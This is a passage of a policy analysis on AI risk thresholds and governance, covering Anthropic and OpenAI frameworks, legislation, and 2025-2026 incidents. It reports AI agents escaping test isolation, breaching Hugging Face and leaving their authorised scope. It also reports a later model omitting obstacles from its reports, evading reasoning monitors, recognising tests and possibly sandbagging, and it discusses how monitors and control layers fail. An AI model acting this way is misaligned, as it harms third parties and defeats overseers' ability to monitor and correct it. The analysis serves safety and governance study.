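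Suppose we expect 0.001 successful attacks a year without AI, and 0.003 once at least one capable model is public. Two companies have each released such a model. If either withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other and the rate would stay at 0.003. Each company could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have tripled the expected rate of attacks. The rate could return to 0.001 only if both companies withdrew their models, either by agreement or because an authority with power over both required it.

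Anthropic's 2026 policy change follows from this problem. The company dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models whatever competitors did. That promise addressed absolute risk, as far as one company can control it, while the new one depends partly on competitors. The marginal comparison is a reasonable guide to the company's own decision, because a release that changes nothing does no harm. But it assumes that rivals will behave the same way whatever Anthropic does. If a release pushes them to move faster or gives them a reason to relax their safeguards, the true marginal risk is higher than the comparison suggests.

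A regulator that covers every developer has much less justification for limiting only the marginal risk each one adds, because people exposed to an attack are not made safer when several companies share responsibility for it.

### The dispute over authority

Starr wanted experts to leave the acceptance of risk to others, and Khlaaf and Myers West explain that he considered it a mark of an autocratic society when experts also make that decision. They argue that AI companies have taken over the decision while governments have failed to make it. Koessler and colleagues, who are much closer to the developers' approach, agree that regulators are the most legitimate source of a limit on risk.

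The dividing line is harder to keep than Starr's rule suggests, because measuring a risk already involves judgements about what matters. An analyst who reports the epidemic above as a 1 in 27 million risk to each person, rather than a 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths, has already partly decided whether it is acceptable. Elected politicians also did not choose most existing limits. HSE officials and the NRC's appointed commissioners proposed theirs, gave reasons and invited comment, under powers that a legislature had given them. An AI company could copy most of that procedure, but voters and legislators could not remove its executives if they disagreed with the limit it chose.

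Companies have made decisions that regulators would normally make. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage rules, guidelines for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. The choice may have been sensible, but it changed which dangers were covered by the company's strictest process, and no outside body had to approve it.

California has deliberately left much of this discretion in place. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the state's law SB 53 into effect, explains that companies design their own risk management under the law, because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later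 rules, and Singer and colleagues don't want it to be the final law on the subject. But like the auditors that Trail of Bits had in mind, officials who check a company against its own limit have no basis for finding that limit too weak.

Pressure to move the decision from companies to government grew in the autumn of 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the US Senate to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It lists ten gaps in British AI safety, the first of which is the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The country's AI Security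 Institute can test models but isn't a regulator, so it can't make a company act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

A government can also decide how much risk is acceptable without involving the public. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, reports that the White House has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging frontier models' cyber risks but doesn't plan to publish it. The columnist thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. Some of the detail could help attackers, but the limit on acceptable risk need not be secret. The NRC keeps secret the detailed profile of the attackers that a nuclear plant must defeat, but it publishes its safety goals.

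### What the public wants

Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll at the November midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

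These answers support having rules, and perhaps having governments write them, but they don't include a figure a regulator could use. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed also disagreed about whether thresholds should be numerical. Researchers could ask people more directly, as Fischhoff did, how much safer a technology would need to be. People would find this harder to answer for AI catastrophes than for cars, because they have no experience of the risk and experts disagree about how large it is now.

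### Government hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned American proposal from November that isn't attached to a bill, would have the government define how dangerous a model is. Federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the health and intelligence agencies, would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to the models, to check that each model's safeguards match its hazard level.

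The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The department sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an uncontrolled release could reach, which depends mainly on how much radioactive material they hold. Biosafety levels depend on the pathogen and the work that people do with it. Neither scale measures how often accidents happen. AI hazard levels built this way would therefore still be capability thresholds, although public agencies would control them and the same levels would apply to every company. The proposal sets no tolerable number of deaths or probability of harm, so the agencies would still have to decide, openly or not, how much risk each set of safeguards may leave.

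Anthropic found its own scale, loosely modelled on biosafety levels, too rigid for future models. Federal agencies usually revise their rules more slowly than a company does, so a federal scale would probably become too rigid sooner. A common scale would still weaken the argument that caution only makes an American company lose ground to careless American rivals, though it wouldn't bind developers in China.

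Other proposals concentrate on emergencies:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force in California | The company, in its own framework | The company's own thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House | The Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk above a stated level of harm |
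| California expert panel | State officials | A system they deem dangerous, if its developer won't act |
| November framework | Federal agencies | The model's hazard level |

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft sets the harm threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. These figures are close to SB 53's, but the draft uses them to decide when the government may step in. The risk must also be "foreseeable" and "imminent", and the draft as reported attaches no probability to either word. A model that added a 1% chance each year of an epidemic killing 100,000 people would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the danger might never count as imminent. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent". Both measures would let the government act to stop a disaster that was already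 developing, but neither limits the risk that a company may run every day.

The Californian panel goes further by also recommending state standards for safety and security, and that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A METR employee had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

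Federal action is less certain, even after the Democrats' victory in the midterms. Their new Senate majority is 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes, but President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators.

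## How capability triggers performed in 2025 and 2026

Until legislators act, developers' own thresholds remain the main check on frontier models. Most of the evidence on how these thresholds have worked over the past eighteen months comes from the companies themselves. It also underrepresents cases where a model fell below a threshold and its developer released it, because the press rarely covers them.

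### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with biological weapons, but it had not shown this either. It applied its third level of protections anyway, which placed some burden on the company and on users with legitimate questions about biology.

Nobody has reported a biological catastrophe involving the model since, but this is weak evidence that the protections worked. Even at the higher yearly probability of 1.5% in the 2025 epidemic forecast, the chance of eighteen months without such an epidemic was about 98%. The Hong trial of mid-2025 models was too small to show whether the precaution had been necessary.

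The case is better evidence about Anthropic's conduct. A rule written beforehand led the company to act when it didn't know the answer. That rule was part of the policy Anthropic rewrote in 2026, so the case does not show how the company would act now.

A hazard analyst would have listed the same danger, because a novice with expert help was already the standard scenario. The analyst would also have asked how many people might try and what would happen if the blocking programs failed. The best evidence in May 2025 was Anthropic's small uplift trial, which did not cover either question. A careful analyst would probably have recommended the precaution too.

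### The Astra pause

OpenAI made a similar judgement about Astra on 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, and announced the next day that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and outside groups test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready, as the Preparedness Framework required.

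Later tests supported the warning, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating by early September. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the kernel, or innermost layer, of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. This was the best result for capability triggers in the two years, because quick tests gave a correct warning several weeks before OpenAI confirmed the rating, and the company tightened its controls in the meantime.

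It is less clear how much of the slowdown the trigger caused, because OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only 17 days earlier. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in development over safety, and quotes its statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, though, OpenAI said it had paused in response to the break-in and used the two weeks to harden its training systems. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

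The trigger itself therefore had a narrower effect than the headlines suggested. It paused the Astra work that fell short of the new security rules and, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), required monitoring of all of Astra's work with tools. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard for safeguards, but some Astra training and testing continued under the new rules. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, or that the new rules were the standard, and the framework's wording doesn't favor either argument.

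An analyst could have listed "a model attacks the company's own network" as a hazard without testing anything, but only tests could show how strong an attacker Astra was, just as the gas vessel's engineers had to test their steel. But the analyst would also have examined the safeguards, which the rating leaves out. According to InfoQ, OpenAI's report on Astra describes a substantial decline in how well the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so one of the safeguards was weakening as the model's abilities grew.

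### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident is the strongest evidence against capability triggers. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems, then into Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and that they ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full cyber risk. The agents obtained limited private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

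OpenAI has named only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a High rating for cyberattacks, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model of similar scale.

The High rating correctly indicated that Sol was a capable hacker. But the thresholds mainly determine which protections a model needs before release or wide internal use, and this harm happened during a capability test, which was itself hazardous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no rating under it could have prompted extra protection.

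Ability also explains only part of what the agents did. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking exercises, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The underlying model would have received the same rating in both setups, despite the difference in risk. OpenAI modeled this test on the incident, which may exaggerate the difference, but even a tenfold difference would matter.

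Developers can fairly defend the rating by replying that a break-in with limited losses was nowhere near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This argument supports the framework less well, because the agents showed that they could get past controls and work together towards something nobody had asked for, and a more capable model could do the same with worse results.

### What OpenAI could have known in July

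OpenAI's account of the accident is detailed enough to separate the information available beforehand from what the investigation revealed, which helps in judging whether somebody should have foreseen it.

| Known or discoverable before the break-in | Learned afterwards |
|---|---|
| The tests ran with fewer safeguards than released products have, and without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere | Which software flaws the agents would exploit, since some were new |
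| In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | That such agents would cooperate on a large scale |
| On 5 July security staff opened an incident after agents had disrupted a shared service, and testing resumed after repairs | That the people leading the response had not understood the agents' communication |
| No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises | That 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another came from those 198 |

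Using only what was known in early July, an engineer could have applied the nuclear industry's single-failure rule and assumed that the isolation would fail, without having to guess how. Without the monitors, an agent that got past the isolation could work for days before anybody noticed, and this is what happened. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

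OpenAI left these tests unmonitored because it had concentrated on training runs and internal use. It thought those were riskier, since they combined strong abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. This was reasoning about hazards and exposure, and it went wrong because it took the isolation for granted. A formal hazard analysis could have contained the same mistake, but somebody would have had to write down the assumption that the isolation would hold, and a reviewer could then have challenged it.

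The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the estimate probably overstates how well the monitors it had in July could have worked.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times: *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has tested the claim, and it is probably too strong, since the table shows that important details were not foreseeable. The general type of accident was foreseeable, however, and an engineer needs to know only the type to add a second barrier.

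CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general counts 80 known incidents, and that OpenAI accuses the state of singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. If even some of the 80 are comparable, they weaken the developers' argument that frontier AI has too little accident history for estimates. If analysts also knew the number of test runs, they could roughly estimate how often agents leave their permitted environment, although the rate would change with each new model.

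### Whether OpenAI had met its own conditions

Outsiders also disagreed about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, published in Fortune on 25 July, reported two disputes, one of them about the models' rating. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the watchdog the Midas Project thought the models looked Critical, a rating that should have stopped their development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

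Johnson conceded that the wording left room for argument. To count as Critical, a model must exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the July attack might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of a kernel. The later Astra tests did include a kernel attack, which makes it a little more plausible that the July models fell short of Critical. But a threshold that experts can't apply to a documented attack is a poor trigger for an urgent decision.

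The other dispute concerned the High level, which requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour when the company uses it internally on a large scale. Critics had claimed in February that OpenAI skipped this requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said the model had not demonstrated. Johnson argued that agents which had attacked another company for days clearly had that ability.

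OpenAI's August account confirms that its usual protections did not cover the tests, which supports the critics' factual claims. The framework may not have required those protections, because a test may not count as large-scale internal use. If it did require them, OpenAI broke a sound rule, but if it didn't, the company could have followed its policy exactly and still had nobody watching the agents, which would reflect worse on the policy itself.

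### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September halt

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held it back because of this propensity, meaning what the model tended to do. The company had already released the previous Astra model with a Critical rating, so the same rating would have given no reason to hold back the new one.

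OpenAI had suitable tests partly because of what happened in July. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it contacts other agents without permission, and whether it declines to exploit a planted trap during difficult exercises from the July benchmark. Safety engineers similarly turn an accident into a hazard log entry and then a test. These sections are in the card's alignment chapter, separate from the chapter on the Preparedness Framework and its thresholds.

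By then, identifying the hazard required little foresight, because agents had left their authorised scope two months earlier. Hazard analysis would have led OpenAI to test for the behaviour, but only the test could show that this model had the problem.

The standard OpenAI applied is hard to reconstruct. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that this model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat these faults as less serious than those of GPT-6.1, but outsiders could check this only if OpenAI published its pass mark.

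IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's own account, reports that on 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access despite the network isolation. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in response to the incident, not to a capability rating. The incident also shows a limit of hazard analysis, since OpenAI had identified this hazard in July and spent weeks strengthening its defences, but they still had a gap.

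### When every new model is over the threshold

Anthropic's biology tests lost much of their value once its models passed most of them. OpenAI has a different problem in cybersecurity, where its tests still distinguish between models but its ratings no longer do. Both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the lighter Sol, are rated Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on browser flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

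GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.7 times as often as the earlier model but received the same rating, because Critical is the top of the scale. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on riskier requests, and it acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Tightening the restrictions was a sensible response to a stronger model, but no threshold required it. If a trigger applies to every new flagship model, a company can't use it to decide which one needs more protection.

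Testers still have tasks that are too hard for the models. In an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, none of the models successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI could therefore define a level above Critical and test for it. It could instead set the strength of its safeguards directly from the success rate, as SaferAI's researchers propose when they pair risk indicators with control indicators.

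Low scores are also harder to interpret than they were in 2025 and so provide less reassurance, though a high score still shows that a model has an ability. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse on tests for the High biological level and made small progress on those for the Critical level. He worries that a model might be holding back. The evidence for that is thin, and small falls can be noise, but OpenAI saw more signs than before that Astra recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes threat modelling for biological and chemical weapons, so reviewers have more than capability scores to consider.

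### The safeguards of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI described four kinds of safeguard for its frontier models: alignment, isolation, systems that block dangerous behaviour, and monitoring. The mix changes at each stage from research to release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded from the events of July that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. The table combines the November account with the monitoring rules from August.

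| Safeguard | What determines where it applies | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated training without live internet | Stage of work | An agent reaching outside systems |
| Monitoring | Ability: Sol's level or above, with wider coverage for Astra | Unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Emergency stop | An alert or a person's order | Continued harm after somebody has noticed it |
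| Alignment training and tests | All stages, with more weight as access widens | Cheating, deception and leaving the assigned task |
| Blocking of dangerous requests and actions | Ability and stage of work | Misuse by people and harmful actions by the model |

A model's capabilities still largely determine how much protection it gets, but these safeguards now address specific hazards, several of which OpenAI encountered in its own incidents. They also depend on the stage of work, which is a rough measure of exposure. For example, OpenAI expects more risk once employees can give a model access to company messages, code and internal systems, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

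Capability will probably remain part of the rules. The Ukrainian report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (РБК-Україна, 2026) describes OpenAI's November proposal that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report, says that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. IT之家 adds that the control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own. OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and gives staff another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. The whole sequence takes about an hour, so if warning signs appeared a day before the harm, as they did in July, OpenAI would have roughly 24 times as long as it needed. Agents working 24 times faster would eliminate that margin,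 so the permitted response time ought to shrink as models speed up.

The layers of safeguards are not fully independent. A model that hides its reasoning can evade a monitor, and one that recognises tests can look better aligned than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of both, so its safeguards could fail together from a common cause.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. METR may be able to measure how often the monitors miss dangerous behaviour. To judge whether that rate is acceptable, METR would also need OpenAI or a regulator to set a limit on how often a model may escape unnoticed.
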